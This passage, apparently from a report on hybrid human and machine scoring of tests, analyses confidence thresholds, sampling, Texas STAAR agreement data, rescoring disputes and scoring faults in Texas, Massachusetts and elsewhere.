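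After each round of corrections, CHiL(L)Grader recalibrates its confidence using the answers it accepted. Those answers already have human grades in a replay but not in live use, where recalibration works only if someone grades a sample of them.

The number of accepted answers to read follows from the usual formula for a percentage:

*n* = 1.96² × *a*(1 − *a*) ÷ *m*²

Here *a* is the expected agreement rate, *m* is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. At 90% agreement and a margin of one percentage point, *n* = 3.84 × 0.09 ÷ 0.0001, or about 3,460.

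| Expected agreement | Answers for a margin of 1 point | Answers for a margin of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6,150 | 1,540 |
| 90% | 3,460 | 865 |
| 95% | 1,825 | 460 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many readings. The sample must be drawn at random from all answers, and only the accepted ones count. If coverage is 70%, getting 865 accepted answers takes a sample of about 1,240.

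A sample that is large enough overall can still be too small for one group. If a group writes 1% of the answers, 3,460 randomly chosen answers include about 35 from that group, which is enough to measure its agreement rate only to within 10 percentage points. Reaching a margin of 2 points would take 86,500 readings if answers were sampled at random from everyone, but only 865 if they were sampled at random from within the group. Those 865 answers would then need less weight in the overall rate. Answers just above the threshold can be sampled separately in the same way, since their accuracy determines whether the threshold is in the right place.

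The choice between a precise estimate and fewer human readings is hardest for small programmes. If an engine accepts 840 answers, the required sample shrinks because it is a large part of the total, but a margin of error of 2 percentage points still takes about 425 readings, half of the accepted answers. With 100 readings, the programme could find 90% agreement when the true rate is anywhere from about 84% to 95%.

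## Deployed systems: Texas and other testing programmes

Texas has published data on how well human raters agreed with the engine, and with each other, on more than a million live answers that a confidence cut sent to people. Replays can't provide this data. Most other programmes have published their rules but not their results.

### How Texas divides the work

In April 2024 Texas's reading and writing tests had 24 written questions, 16 short-answer questions and 8 essays. According to the Texas Education Agency, the engine has two models for each short-answer question. Both learn from the final human scores, and a logistic regression combines their outputs into one score. Essays get separate scores for ideas and for language conventions. For each score, one model learns from the first rater's scores and another from the second rater's, which imitates the way the state adds two raters' scores.

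A probit model then estimates the probability that the engine's score will match the final human score. Like the logistic formula described earlier, it adds up weighted inputs, which here describe the pattern of the two models' outputs. But it uses the normal curve to turn the sum into a probability, so a sum of 0 gives 0.50 and a sum of 1 gives 0.84. The agency converts these probabilities to percentiles by comparing them with the probabilities for answers it kept out of the engine's training. An answer at the 8th percentile has lower confidence than 92% of those answers.

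For essays, the engine puts the confidence values for ideas and conventions on a common scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and adds them. High confidence in the conventions score can therefore offset low confidence in the ideas score. For example, values of −2 for ideas and +1.5 for conventions add up to −0.5, which is too close to the average to fall below the cut.

Every answer goes through these steps:

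1. Simple rules give a 0 to blank answers, refusals and some others, such as essays of fewer than nine words. No person reads these.
2. A random 10% of answers goes to human raters.
3. Answers that the engine flags as unusual go to expert raters.
4. Answers with a confidence below the 10th percentile go to human raters.
5. The engine's score stands for all the others.

Raters don't see the engine's score, and the rater's score is final. More than a third of the answers that reached ordinary raters in spring 2024 came from the random sample. If raters get random and doubtful answers in the same queue, the mix should limit the drift that can occur when people read only doubtful ones.

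| Reason for human scoring | Short answers | Essays | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 634,980 | 291,526 | 9.6% |
| Unusual answer | 103,508 | 118,963 | 2.3% |
| Low confidence | 1,056,934 | 531,613 | 16.4% |
| All human-scored answers | 1,795,422 | 942,102 | 28.2% |
| Machine score stands | 4,672,391 | 2,280,473 | 71.8% |

The introduction to the agency's report puts the share of machine scores at 72.2% and of human scores at 28.2%, which add up to 100.4%. The 72.2% is for short answers alone.

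### Why a 10% cut sent 16% of answers

Two versions of the engine could send answers to raters. The first was trained on data from field tests in 2022 and 2023. A few days after testing ended, the state's contractor retrained the engine on some of the new human scores from the random sample and rescored every answer. Human raters scored any answer for which either version's confidence was below that version's 10th percentile.

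If each of the two versions flags 100 of 1,000 answers and 20 answers are on both lists, raters get 180. The short answers were close to this, with 18% of those outside the random sample going to raters because of low confidence. If each version had flagged exactly 10%, only about 2% of answers would have been on both lists, compared with 1% if the lists were unrelated. So the two versions may have disagreed a good deal about which answers were doubtful.

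The real overlap was probably larger, because some of the cuts must have flagged more than a tenth of answers. On the grade 7 essay, 24.3% of all answers went to raters for low confidence, but two cuts of 10% could flag at most 20%.

A cut at the 10th percentile flags a tenth of the answers used to set it, but it may flag a different share of live answers. For the retrained engine, the agency set each cut on 376 to 3,462 answers per question. With 376 essays, chance alone could make the cut flag from 7% to 13% of live ones. The answers may also have been easier to score than usual, since the agency notes that raters had agreed on most of the answers in its retraining data. Easier answers have higher confidence values, so a cut set on them would flag more than a tenth of ordinary answers.

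### Low-confidence short answers

The next table gives exact agreement averaged over questions.

| Short answers | Random sample: two raters | Random sample: engine and human | Low confidence: two raters | Low confidence: engine and human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 one-point questions (sentence rewriting) | 93.9% | 95.7% | 88.5% | 84.7% |
| 8 two-point questions (reading) | 75.8% | 78.5% | 69.4% | 60.4% |
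| All 16 questions | 84.8% | 87.1% | 78.9% | 72.5% |

The engine's agreement with the final human score was 15 points lower on low-confidence answers than in the random sample, and its QWK fell from 0.86 to 0.61. Agreement between two human raters dropped less, by 6 points, and their QWK fell from 0.82 to 0.69. The engine matched the human score more often than two raters matched each other in the random sample, but less often on low-confidence answers, so the confidence cutoff selected answers on which people were more consistent than the engine.

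On the 16.3% of short answers sent to human raters, 72.5% of the engine's scores would have matched a human score, while 78.9% of the human scores match the score that another rater would give. Human scoring therefore raises agreement by 6.4 points on these answers, or about one point over all short answers, which is roughly 68,000 scores. Counting the second reading given to a quarter of the answers, each additional match took about 20 readings. It took 33 on the one-point questions and 14 on the two-point questions.

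This estimate uses agreement between two raters to measure how accurate a single human score is, but accuracy could improve by a different amount than agreement does. If raters make errors independently and equally often, the agreement rates on one-point questions imply that a rater is wrong on 3% of ordinary answers and 6% of low-confidence ones.

The agency also measured the two agreement rates slightly differently. It compared the engine with the final score, which an expert had settled in some cases, but compared raters with each other. The engine would probably agree a little less often with a single rater. Expert resolution also improves some of the scores that students receive. Both points suggest the true gain is somewhat larger than 6.4 points.

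The agreement figures also cover answers that only the older version of the engine had flagged, but the engine scores in the comparison all come from the retrained version, which may have scored some of those answers with high confidence. Sending raters only the answers that the retrained engine flagged would probably save many readings and lose little of the gain.

### The same cut on different questions

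The gain from human scoring varied widely between questions, although Texas applied the same percentile to all of them.

| Question | Low-confidence answers | Two raters | Engine and human | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 10, reading | 71,885 | 76.6% | 59.6% | 17.0 points |
| Grade 9, reading | 80,524 | 77.8% | 63.9% | 13.9 points |
| Grade 4, reading | 63,919 | 61.7% | 56.7% | 5.0 points |
| Grade 7, sentence rewriting | 59,890 | 90.2% | 90.4% | −0.2 points |
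| Grade 9, sentence rewriting | 75,321 | 94.6% | 95.1% | −0.4 points |

The first two questions account for about a third of the total gain but only 14% of the low-confidence answers. On the last two, the engine did as well as a second rater even on the answers with the lowest confidence, so by this measure about 135,000 human scores did not improve the results. Moving human readings from the last two questions to the first two, instead of using a fixed share per question, would probably have improved more scores at the same cost.

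Low agreement between the engine and human raters doesn't by itself justify more human readings. On the grade 4 reading question, the engine matched the human score on only 72.4% of the random sample, but two human raters matched each other on 67.9%. Another rater's score would have been no more dependable than the engine's on a typical answer.

Human scoring also corrected the engine's tendency to score some questions too low and others too high. On the low-confidence answers to the grade 10 reading question, the engine gave an average of 1.17 points out of 2 and the raters gave 1.41. On a grade 3 reading question, the engine's average was 1.34 and the raters' was 1.15. These errors nearly cancel when averaged over all 16 questions, but each student takes only one grade's test.

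The agency's agreement tables don't separate accepted answers from low-confidence ones in the random sample, but subtraction gives an estimate of how often the accepted scores matched human scores. If the 18% of answers with low confidence matched 72.5% of the time in this sample too, the others must have matched about 90% of the time to produce the overall 87.1%. The same calculation for two raters gives 86%. The accepted machine scores therefore seem to be, on average, at least as consistent with human scores as a second rater's would be.

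The overall figure may be inflated, because the engine had been trained on about a fifth of the short answers in the random sample. The effect is probably small, since agreement was no higher in the full random sample than on answers the engine had not seen, where it was 87.8%.

### Essays

For essays, the two-rater comparison is possible only on the rubric's own scale, before the state adds the scores together. The next table shows exact agreement averaged over the eight essay questions and both dimensions.

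| Pair | Random sample | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| First and second rater | 66.5% | 54.9% |
| First rater and first model | 66.5% | 52.3% |
| Second rater and second model | 70.6% | 55.2% |

On low-confidence essays, the models agreed with a rater about as often as two raters agreed with each other. The confidence cutoff picked out essays that are hard for both people and models. Human scoring is therefore harder to justify for essays than for short answers, and it costs more because each essay gets two readings.

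The reported scores show less clearly how much human raters help. The engine exactly matched the reported human score on 38% of low-confidence essays for ideas and 38% for conventions, compared with 54% and 58% in the random sample. It was off by more than one point on 18% of low-confidence essays for ideas and 17% for conventions, compared with 10% and 9%. But Texas has no second pair of raters for the same essays, so nobody knows how often the totals from two pairs of human raters would match.

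The strongest reason to keep people involved is again that the engine scored too high or too low on average on some questions. On the grade 9 essay, raters gave low-confidence essays an average of 2.27 out of 4 for conventions, and the engine gave 1.83. On the grade 4 essay, raters gave an average of 2.09 out of 6 for ideas, and the engine gave 2.52. The average scores of the first and second raters were almost identical on every essay question, so their disagreements mostly cancel out across students, but an engine that is too strict on one question can lower the scores of thousands of students.

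Agreement on reported scores was lowest for the grade 10 essay. For conventions, the engine matched the human score on only 27.4% of low-confidence essays. This question also had the smallest retraining set, 2,515 essays, because few human scores had arrived in time. The agency plans to get human scores back sooner.

### Flags for unusual answers in Texas

Texas also uses flags that don't depend on confidence. The most common one marks answers in which too many of the words never appeared in the training answers. The retrained engine put this flag on about 65,000 answers. On nearly every question, expert raters gave at least 97% of the flagged answers a 0, so the agency may stop sending them to human raters.

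A second flag marks essays with unusual scores, either because the two models' scores are more than one point apart or because a very short essay got more than the minimum. About 30,000 essays had this flag, and their human scores covered the whole scale. On the grade 6 essay, experts gave 48% of the flagged responses a 0 for ideas and 28% a score of 4 or more out of 6. These essays needed a human rater, but the agency is considering using ordinary raters instead of experts.

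### Results by student group

The agency compared the engine's scores with human raters' scores for boys and girls, Black, Latino and White students, students from low-income families, and emergent bilingual students, who are still learning English. In every group, the engine matched the human score on 78.1% to 78.8% of answers to two-point questions and 95.4% to 95.8% of answers to one-point questions.

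Emergent bilingual students wrote 23% of the answers in the random sample. The Texas engine's average scores for them were slightly higher than the raters', by at most 0.04 standard deviations in each type of question, whereas the California engine described earlier tended to give English learners lower scores than people did. On essays, the Texas engine matched the human score for ideas more often for emergent bilingual students (57.3%) than for White students (50.8%), probably because weaker essays more often get a 0, which is easier to match than a score in the middle of the scale.

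The agency accepts a short-answer engine if its exact agreement with human scores is no more than 5.25 points below the agreement between two raters, its QWK is no more than 0.10 below theirs, and its average score is within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average. Every question met these limits in the random sample as a whole, but the grade 10 reading question narrowly missed the exact agreement limit for boys and for emergent bilingual students.

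These comparisons pool all confidence levels. They show that the engine agrees with human raters about equally well across groups, but not whether the confidence cutoff sends a fair share of each group's doubtful answers to raters.

### A share as a target

The Texas Education Agency says at least 25% of answers in each subject and grade or course go to human raters, so the amount of human scoring is itself a target. In its 2024 results, the agency considers letting only the retrained engine choose the low-confidence answers. The human share would then fall to about 21%, so the agency suggests raising the confidence cutoff or enlarging the random sample to get back to 25%.

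A larger random sample measures the engine's performance more precisely, but on most questions it replaces machine scores that already agree with human scores as well as a second rater's do. A higher confidence cut sends human raters the answers just above the old cut, where the gain from human scoring is unknown and probably smaller than the 6.4-point average. A third option, based on the results for individual questions, is to raise the cut only on questions where people clearly do better than the engine.

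Since December 2025 Texas has also rescored essays automatically when a student is within one point of the next performance level, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Updated December 2025 STAAR Administration Reporting Events*.

### Cutting within each batch

Texas sets its confidence cutoffs using earlier answers, so the share of answers sent to raters for low confidence varied by question, from 12.0% to 24.3%. Measurement Incorporated, a scoring company, avoids this variation by flagging the least confident 10% of each batch as it arrives. Tests come in over several weeks, and a cutoff based on all the answers could not be set until the last ones arrived. Flagging within batches keeps the raters' workload steady and lets the company report scores on time.

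As with a fixed share per question, a difficult batch may get too few readings and an easy one too many. But the company's batches seem to have been much alike. Its researchers compared the batch cut with a single 10% cut on ten questions, each with more than 70,000 answers. The two rules shared between 91.0% and 98.1% of their flagged answers, and kappa ranged from 0.901 to 0.979. On the question with the lowest agreement, each rule flagged about 600 answers that the other did not, out of 71,140.

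The answers flagged by the batch cut had slightly higher confidence, as expected when a batch contains few doubtful answers. The researchers found no significant difference in how many answers the two rules flagged, but both flag about 10% by design, so a difference was very unlikely.

The comparison shows that batching does little harm to a 10% cut, but it does not show that 10% is the right share. The researchers did not examine whether people scored the flagged answers better than the engine did, or whether the answers just above the cut also needed a human rater. They suggest comparing both rules with expert judgements of borderline answers. The two rules may also agree less closely in a programme with smaller batches, or in one where strong and weak schools test in different weeks.

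### Flags without a confidence cut

Older essay engines relied on flags for unusual answers. Pearson's Intelligent Essay Assessor flagged essays that seemed off topic, not in English, or highly unusual or creative. In *Improving Reliability Throughout the Automated Scoring Development Process*, Foltz, Rosenstein and colleagues (2012) tested these flags on about 24,000 essays from an online Texas writing test in April 2011. People and the engine both scored every essay, so the researchers could compare the flagged essays directly with the rest.

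| Essay question | Essays | Exact agreement | Off by more than one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 717 flagged | 53.0% | 3.1% |
| 1 | All others | 55.2% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 630 flagged | 58.9% | 3.8% |
| 2 | All others | 60.7% | 1.4% |

Foltz and colleagues conclude that the flags work, though exact agreement between machine and human scores was only 2 percentage points lower on flagged essays. With 1,347 flagged essays, a gap that small could be due to chance. The flags were better at finding large errors, at least on the second question, where such errors were almost three times as common among flagged essays. Even there, the machine score was within one point of the human score on 96% of flagged essays.

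The 15-point drop on low-confidence short answers in Texas suggests that a confidence model trained on past matches finds ordinary scoring errors much better than flags for strange essays do, though the tests and engines differ too much for an exact comparison. The methods also have different purposes. A flag that catches a few answers written to fool the engine can be worthwhile even if most flagged answers were scored correctly.

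Zhang, Chen and Ruan (2016), in *Evaluating the Advisory Flags and Machine Scoring Difficulty*, studied the flags in e-rater, the essay-scoring engine of the testing organisation ETS. Some flags were more consistent than others at detecting answers that the engine and human raters were likely to score differently. A programme should therefore check each flag separately, as Texas did, instead of sending every flagged answer to an expert.

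### Disagreement as the trigger

In the GRE design that Ramineni and colleagues studied, a conflict between e-rater's score and a human rater's triggers another human rating, so no confidence estimate is needed. Comparing the two scores catches an engine error even when the engine's confidence is 0.99, and it can also catch a careless human score. A confidence cutoff catches neither kind of error in the answers it accepts.

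The check can also protect groups of students from bias in the engine. On the GRE before 2012, e-rater's average scores differed notably from the human raters' for some demographic groups. The check kept these differences from harming the reported scores.

A disagreement rule improves human scoring but can't replace most of it, because every essay still needs at least one human reading. If the scores conflict on 10% of essays, the programme pays for 1.1 human readings per essay, while Texas pays for fewer than half a reading per answer.

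ETS used a similar arrangement on the TOEFL, its English test for university applicants. By ETS's account, the engine and a person both evaluated every response, and a second person reviewed it if they disagreed. ETS changed the test in January 2026 (Manna, Li and colleagues, *TOEFL iBT® Technical Manual*). According to ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements*, the engine will score the speaking and writing responses, and human ratings remain important because the engine learns from them.

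It is less clear how many responses human raters still read. According to an ETS document quoted by TOEFL Resources, a website about the test, raters "review a sample of the machine-scored responses". The website notes that this wording is vague. The phrase could mean a random sample, taken as a check, or only the responses with doubtful scores.

### Hybrid marking at Cambridge

Cambridge English combines automated and human marking in much the same way as Texas. *A guide to hybrid marking of Writing* covers its digital exams from B1 to C1 on the CEFR scale. Each exam has its own engine, trained on tens of thousands of responses marked by certified examiners. A confidence model picks out responses for examiners, and separate checks look for unusual answers and possible cheating. Examiners also mark a random share of responses. A candidate's final score can come from the engine or an examiner.

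*Building a validity argument for the Speaking test* (Cambridge English, 2020) describes how the Linguaskill speaking test sends a response to human examiners when confidence in it is low. Some of the doubt about a speaking score arises before scoring starts, because a program first has to recognise the words. On an online speaking test, the speech recogniser's confidence helped predict when an automated score would be unreliable.

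Cambridge promises the same accuracy as human marking, but the guide gives neither the threshold nor the share of responses that examiners mark. Cambridge researchers Chakravarty and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence. They tested confidence models on 644 responses from 322 candidates in a high-stakes English exam. Fifteen examiners marked every response, and the reference scores were based on their marks, adjusted statistically for how strict or lenient each examiner was.

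The model gives a probability to each possible score, then adds up the probabilities within each CEFR level. Suppose a level covers scores up to 31, and the model gives probabilities of 0.3 to a score of 29, 0.3 to 30, 0.2 to 31 and 0.2 to 32. No single score has a probability above 0.3, but the model's confidence that the candidate belongs in that level is 0.8. This avoids sending a response to an examiner because of a one-point doubt that doesn't affect the result. The training also penalises a prediction more heavily the further it is from the correct score.

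Without a confidence model, the engine placed 91.6% of candidates at the right level. The best confidence model had a reported F1 of 0.97. F1 combines the share of accepted scores that are right with the share of right scores that the model accepts. Accepting every score would give an F1 of 0.96, because most of the scores were already right.

The most any version released with no wrong levels was 47% of scores. That version released 68% at 99% agreement, 80% at 97% and 98% at 95%. As in the replays, these agreement figures count held-back responses as right, so at 97% overall agreement close to 4% of the released scores would lead to a wrong level.

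The result for 100% agreement depends on very few candidates, because a single confident error determines how many scores the model can release. The version that released 47% had an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than chance, while another with an AUROC of 0.85 could release only 30%. Even with no errors in the scores released for about 150 candidates, the true error rate could be as high as 2%.

Chakravarty and colleagues report that their best version for this target could release 99% of scores while keeping agreement at 95%, but this doesn't fit the test set. The engine alone got 27 of the 322 candidates wrong, so reaching 95% means correcting at least 11 of them. Holding back 1% of the 644 responses would send examiners only about 6, and correcting one response can fix at most one candidate. The 99% figure may come from a different set of responses. Until that is clear, the lower release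 rates are a safer guide.

### Rules that limit machine scoring

England's exams regulator, Ofqual, doesn't allow AI to be the only or the main marker of the qualifications it regulates. Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, explains that the rules require human judgement in marking decisions. A system like the Texas one, in which most answers get only a machine score, would probably break these rules, however accurate its confidence values were.

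Williamson discusses possible designs with AI as the main marker, including a human second mark for every response or only some. Second-marking every response would keep a person involved in each decision but remove most of the saving. Second-marking only some would save more, but some students would get a result that no person had checked. Williamson leaves open how much human involvement is enough, and encourages exam boards to explore AI as a check on human markers.

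## What human rescoring shows about accepted scores

Most answers above a confidence threshold never reach a person. But in Texas, a school district or parent who doubts a score on the state tests can ask for a human rescoring. It costs $50 unless the score changes, and the rater can raise the score but not lower it. The requests cover both answers that people originally scored and answers that the engine scored.

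### Requests and results in Texas

The table shows the rescoring requests for the spring reading tests. The request counts and the 2026 result come from Menchaca. The 2025 result comes from News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), reprinted from The Dallas Morning News.

| Year | Requests | Scores raised | Share raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,758 | | |
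| 2025 | 21,620 | About 6,200 by the end of July | 28% |
| 2026 | 64,489 | More than 13,300 | 21% |

Requests tripled between 2025 and 2026 but corrections only doubled, and about one in six of the extra 43,000 requests raised a score. The 2024 figure may not be comparable with the others. Dallas alone asked for a review of more than 4,600 answers that year, more than the statewide total, so the state may have counted whole tests while Dallas counted answers.

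Dallas has sent large numbers of tests for human rescoring every year. Scores went up on 43% of them in 2024, 35% of 5,420 in 2025, and 34% of more than 5,100 in 2026. In 2025, about 85% of roughly 450 third-grade tests went up, and in nearly 40% of cases the score rose by 4 points or more on a 10-point scale. Without third grade, the 2025 rate falls to about 30%. Statewide, about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted went up.

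A few points can affect whether a student passes and how a school is rated. At one Dallas high school, 22 of 59 resubmitted tests came back with higher scores, and seven of those students went from failing the English test to passing. Scores also count toward Texas's A–F school ratings, and repeated failing ratings can lead to a state takeover of a district. Arlington submitted 4,370 rescoring requests in 2025, but the ratings came out before the results, the Star-Telegram reported. After an appeal, six Arlington schools gained a letter grade and 38 others gained points, according to CBS News' *Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA*.

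### The dispute

District leaders see the raised scores as evidence that the original scoring is unreliable. The Dallas superintendent, Stephanie Elizalde, said that one such year might be an outlier but that two made a pattern. She asked the state to change the system so that districts and families could trust it, but she didn't ask it to drop the engine. In Alpine, a district of about 900 students, scores rose on 37% of the 79 tests resubmitted. The superintendent there, Michelle Rinehart, objected that the rating system treats each score as exact.

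Cave (2025), in *STAAR rescoring issue highlights need to slow down, get testing bill right*, written for the teachers' association ATPE, argues that districts must either accept flawed scores and the penalties that follow or put up $50 per student to challenge them. *STAAR test scores are low as we all knew they would be*, an article by the union Texas AFT, reports educators' concerns about transparency and algorithmic bias, and says that some wanted a pilot period before the state relied on the engine.

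The Texas Education Agency replies that the raised scores are a very small part of the total. It told Rinehart that districts usually appeal only tests whose scores have a reasonable chance of changing, that they request rescoring of both human-scored and machine-scored answers, and that the differences come from the scoring scale and "the inherent variability in evaluating writing". It also told The Austin Chronicle that it compares the engine with human scores throughout the scoring period. If the engine doesn't match them well enough, the agency pauses scoring, reprograms the engine and rescores every affected answer.

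A group of districts had sued the state partly over machine scoring, and a court ruled against them in July 2025. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that rescoring can show whether the engine and a human grader agreed, but not necessarily which of them was right. That is true of any one essay, but if the engine were too strict, raters rescoring thousands of essays would raise its scores much more often than lower them, which would be evidence against it. The Texas results can't show such an imbalance because the state doesn't lower scores on review. The agency could settle much of the argument by having raters record the score they would have given and publishing how many of those scores were lower than the original.

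### How many scores ordinary disagreement would raise

A high share of raised scores does not necessarily mean that anything went wrong. In the random check sample from spring 2024, the engine's score for ideas differed from the reported human score on 46% of essays. If half of those engine scores were too low, human raters would raise the ideas score on about 23% of essays picked at random.

That is close to the statewide results of 28% and 21%. The comparison is rough, because the requests include tests that people scored first and the engine may have changed since 2024. But it suggests that much of the statewide rate could come from ordinary disagreement between two scorings of the same essay, combined with a rule that keeps only increases.

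Districts did no better than a random draw, even though they chose which tests to send. One likely reason is that they choose tests where another point would change the result, whether or not the score looks wrong. The $50 fee, which districts owe only when a score doesn't go up, also affects the choice. If *q* is the chance that a score goes up and *V* is what the increase is worth to the district, a request pays off on average when *qV* is greater than $50 × (1 − *q*). A district that values an increase at $200 should therefore send any test with more than a 20% chance of one. Dallas would have owed about $176,000 for its unchanged tests in 2025, or $93 for each test that went up. The principal of the Dallas high school said few families there could risk $50 on a second opinion. A student's chance of a correction therefore depends partly on whether the district pays.

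Some other statistics in the dispute are even less informative. Nearly 90% of the 250 or more districts that sent tests for rescoring in 2026 had at least one score go up, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), which summarises the Tribune's reporting. If each test has a 21% chance of a higher score, a district that sends ten tests has a 90% chance of at least one increase.

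The agency's side has a weak statistic too. San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026) reports that scores changed on less than 0.5% of all open-ended reading answers. But more than 3.2 million students took the tests, and the number of rescoring requests equaled about 2% of that number. Nearly all the other scores stayed the same because nobody reviewed them.

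The check sample better indicates how many scores a full rereading would change. By the same subtraction used earlier for short answers, about 57% of the accepted machine scores for ideas in spring 2024 would have matched a human score. If half of the mismatches were too low, human raters would have raised nearly half a million of the 2.28 million accepted essay scores and lowered about as many. Most of these changes would not correct clear mistakes, since a second pair of raters would also have disagreed with the first pair on many essays. The estimate still shows that the number of raised scores depends mainly on how many essays people send in for rescoring.

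### Why the 58% needs a denominator

The engine had set 58% of the scores that went up in 2026, and people had set the other 42%. Whether the engine's scores went up at a higher rate than human scores depends on how many of the 64,489 requests were for machine scores, which the published results don't include. The next table gives the rates for several possible values, treating each request as one score.

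| Share of requests that the engine scored first | Machine scores raised | Human scores raised |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 17% |
| 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 72% | 17% | 31% |
| 80% | 15% | 43% |

In spring 2024 the engine's score stood for about 72% of answers. If districts requested rescoring at the same rate for machine-scored and human-scored answers, rescoring raised the human scores nearly twice as often as the machine scores. The difference would be larger if districts singled out machine-scored essays, as Arlington seems to have done. Rescoring would have raised the engine's scores more often than the raters' scores only if the engine had scored fewer than 58% of the answers in the requests.

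Texas gives people the answers on which the engine has low confidence, and two raters agree less often on those. If the threshold works, human scores should therefore change more often than engine scores when rescored, so even a reliable comparison wouldn't show that people score less accurately than the engine.

A fair comparison would take a random sample of accepted machine scores and a random sample of human scores from the same confidence range, and give both to new raters who can't see the original scores. The existing check sample provides the machine scores for this, and unlike the requests, it doesn't depend on which districts could pay or which tests they chose.

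### What ordinary disagreement can't explain

The third-grade results from 2025 are harder to dismiss. The rate was 70% across the state and 85% in Dallas, about three times what a random draw would give. The increases are also unusually large. In the 2024 check sample, the engine was off by more than one point on about 10% of essays for ideas and 9% for conventions, so gains of 4 points or more should be rare.

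The 85% figure probably has more to do with a fault that affected one question or one grade than with teachers' skill at spotting wrong scores, because teachers also chose the tests in the other grades and had far less success. The engine had a fault of this kind in 2024, when it tended to score some questions too low. If teachers' skill does explain the figure, it doesn't show how common the errors were. Nobody has published who scored those third-grade tests first, so the fault could also lie with a group of human raters. These results are the critics' best evidence, and they are a good reason to reread a random sample of that year's third-grade essays, including those that no district submitted.

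David DeMatthews, a professor of educational leadership at the University of Texas, told The Austin Chronicle that the rescoring results worry him but are not decisive evidence against automated scoring. He is more concerned that people may stop monitoring it closely over the years.

### Corrections that did not involve the engine

In September 2026 Texas raised the scores of about 27,200 students, twice as many as the requests did. The engine hadn't scored any of the answers involved, so these increases didn't correct machine scoring. The Gilmer Mirror's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026), a reprint from The Texas Tribune, explains that the answers were text-entry responses, in which students type a number, a word or a short phrase. Experts review these responses every year to find ones that deserve credit but don't fit the original scoring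 rules, such as "ferst" for "first". The review covered more than 1.6 million exams and raised scores on 1.7% of them.

### Rereading essays just below a cut

In December 2025, Texas began automatic hand rescoring for students one point short of the next performance level, with no request or fee needed. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*, a 2025 law, House Bill 8, requires automatic hand rescoring of certain reading tests from the 2027–28 school year, and the agency chose to start early.

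Of the terms in the threshold formula, the rule uses only *L*, the loss from a wrong score, while a confidence cut uses only *p*, the probability that the score is right. The value of a human reading depends on both. Suppose a wrong performance level costs $50, other errors cost nothing, and two human readings cost $2 and always give the right score. The chances in the fourth column are invented.

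| Essay | Student's total | Confidence | Chance that a reading changes the level | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 point below the cut | 0.98 | 1% | $0.50 |
| B | 1 point below the cut | 0.60 | 20% | $10.00 |
| C | 4 points below the cut | 0.60 | 1% | $0.50 |
| D | Exactly at the cut | 0.60 | 20% | $10.00 |

A confidence threshold of 0.70 sends B, C and D to raters, while the Texas rule sends A and B. Only B and D are worth the $2, because for both the engine's confidence is low and a one-point change would alter the result.

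The Texas rule misses D because it applies only below the cut. Students who fall just short get a second chance, while students who reach the cut through a generous score keep that score. Suppose 2,000 students are near a cut, and 1,000 deserve to pass and 1,000 don't. Suppose also that the engine puts 20% of each group on the wrong side and that raters would do so 10% of the time, independently of the engine. Finally, assume everyone who fails is one point short.

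| Who gets a human rescoring | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed | Total errors | Students who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 200 | 200 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Only those who failed | 20 | 280 | 300 | 1,260 |
| Everyone near the cut | 100 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |

Rereading only the responses of students who failed removes nearly all the wrongful failures and a quarter of all errors, but 260 too many students pass. If the raters were no more accurate than the engine, the total would stay at 400 errors, but more of them would be wrongful passes, with 40 students wrongly failed and 360 wrongly passed.

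A state can reasonably prefer this, because a wrong failure can put a student in a remedial class or delay graduation, while a wrong pass may do less harm. The bias is a problem for school ratings, though, because the pass rate rises even if no one writes any better. If the 2,000 students in the example belonged to a group of 40,000, the pass rate would rise by 0.65 percentage points. A rise between 2025 and 2026 could come partly from the new rule. Texas could correct for this by also rereading a sample of essays from students exactly at the cut and using the results to adjust the pass rates, without lowering any student's score.

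Districts have already applied the rule more broadly. One told the Tribune that it used the automatic rescoring as a guide and requested rescoring for students who were two points short. In Dallas, automatic and requested rescoring together raised the 2026 ratings of five schools before the state published them.

Selecting by consequence also takes longer than selecting by confidence. An engine can flag a doubtful essay as soon as it scores it, but nobody knows which students are one point short until the whole test has a score. When the Texas Education Agency first used the rule, the initial data file for districts lacked totals for the tests it had sent for rescoring. The new tests will leave less time. According to the agency's *Overview of House Bill 8* (2025), students will write their essays in April and take the rest of the year-end test in May, and districts must have results within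 two business days after testing ends. Raters would have to reread every essay from a test near a cut in those two days, unless the state reports first and corrects the scores later.

### A scoring fault in Massachusetts

Massachusetts gives school districts preliminary test results each summer, with a period in which to report problems. In mid-July 2025, a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed that some scores didn't fit the students' essays, an error the state's own checks had apparently missed. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, an assistant superintendent, reread three of the essays. She told Boston.com that one score was off by one point, another was off by two, and the third was a 0 out of 7 where she would have given a 6 (*More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, 2025).

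The state's testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and rescored the affected essays, and the problem was resolved by early August. The education department blamed a temporary technical issue, which had affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, across 145 districts. That is almost ten essays per district on average, though the department described it as one or two students per district.

People had also scored 10% of the essays as a check. If the fault struck at random, about 140 of the bad scores were among those 75,000 essays, too few to noticeably change the average agreement rate. If raters normally match the engine on 70% of essays but matched it on none of the 140, agreement would fall by 0.13 percentage points, well within the 0.33-point margin of error for a sample that size. A list of the largest differences would have been more useful, because a 0 from the engine next to a 6 from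 a person stands out even among 75,000 pairs of scores.

A confidence threshold might not have helped either. If the fault damaged the text before it reached the engine, the engine may have assigned high confidence to a 0 for a nearly empty page. If the fault came after scoring, the confidence value was for a different score from the one the student received. The teacher could find the error because she knew what her students could write, and reporting it cost the district nothing.

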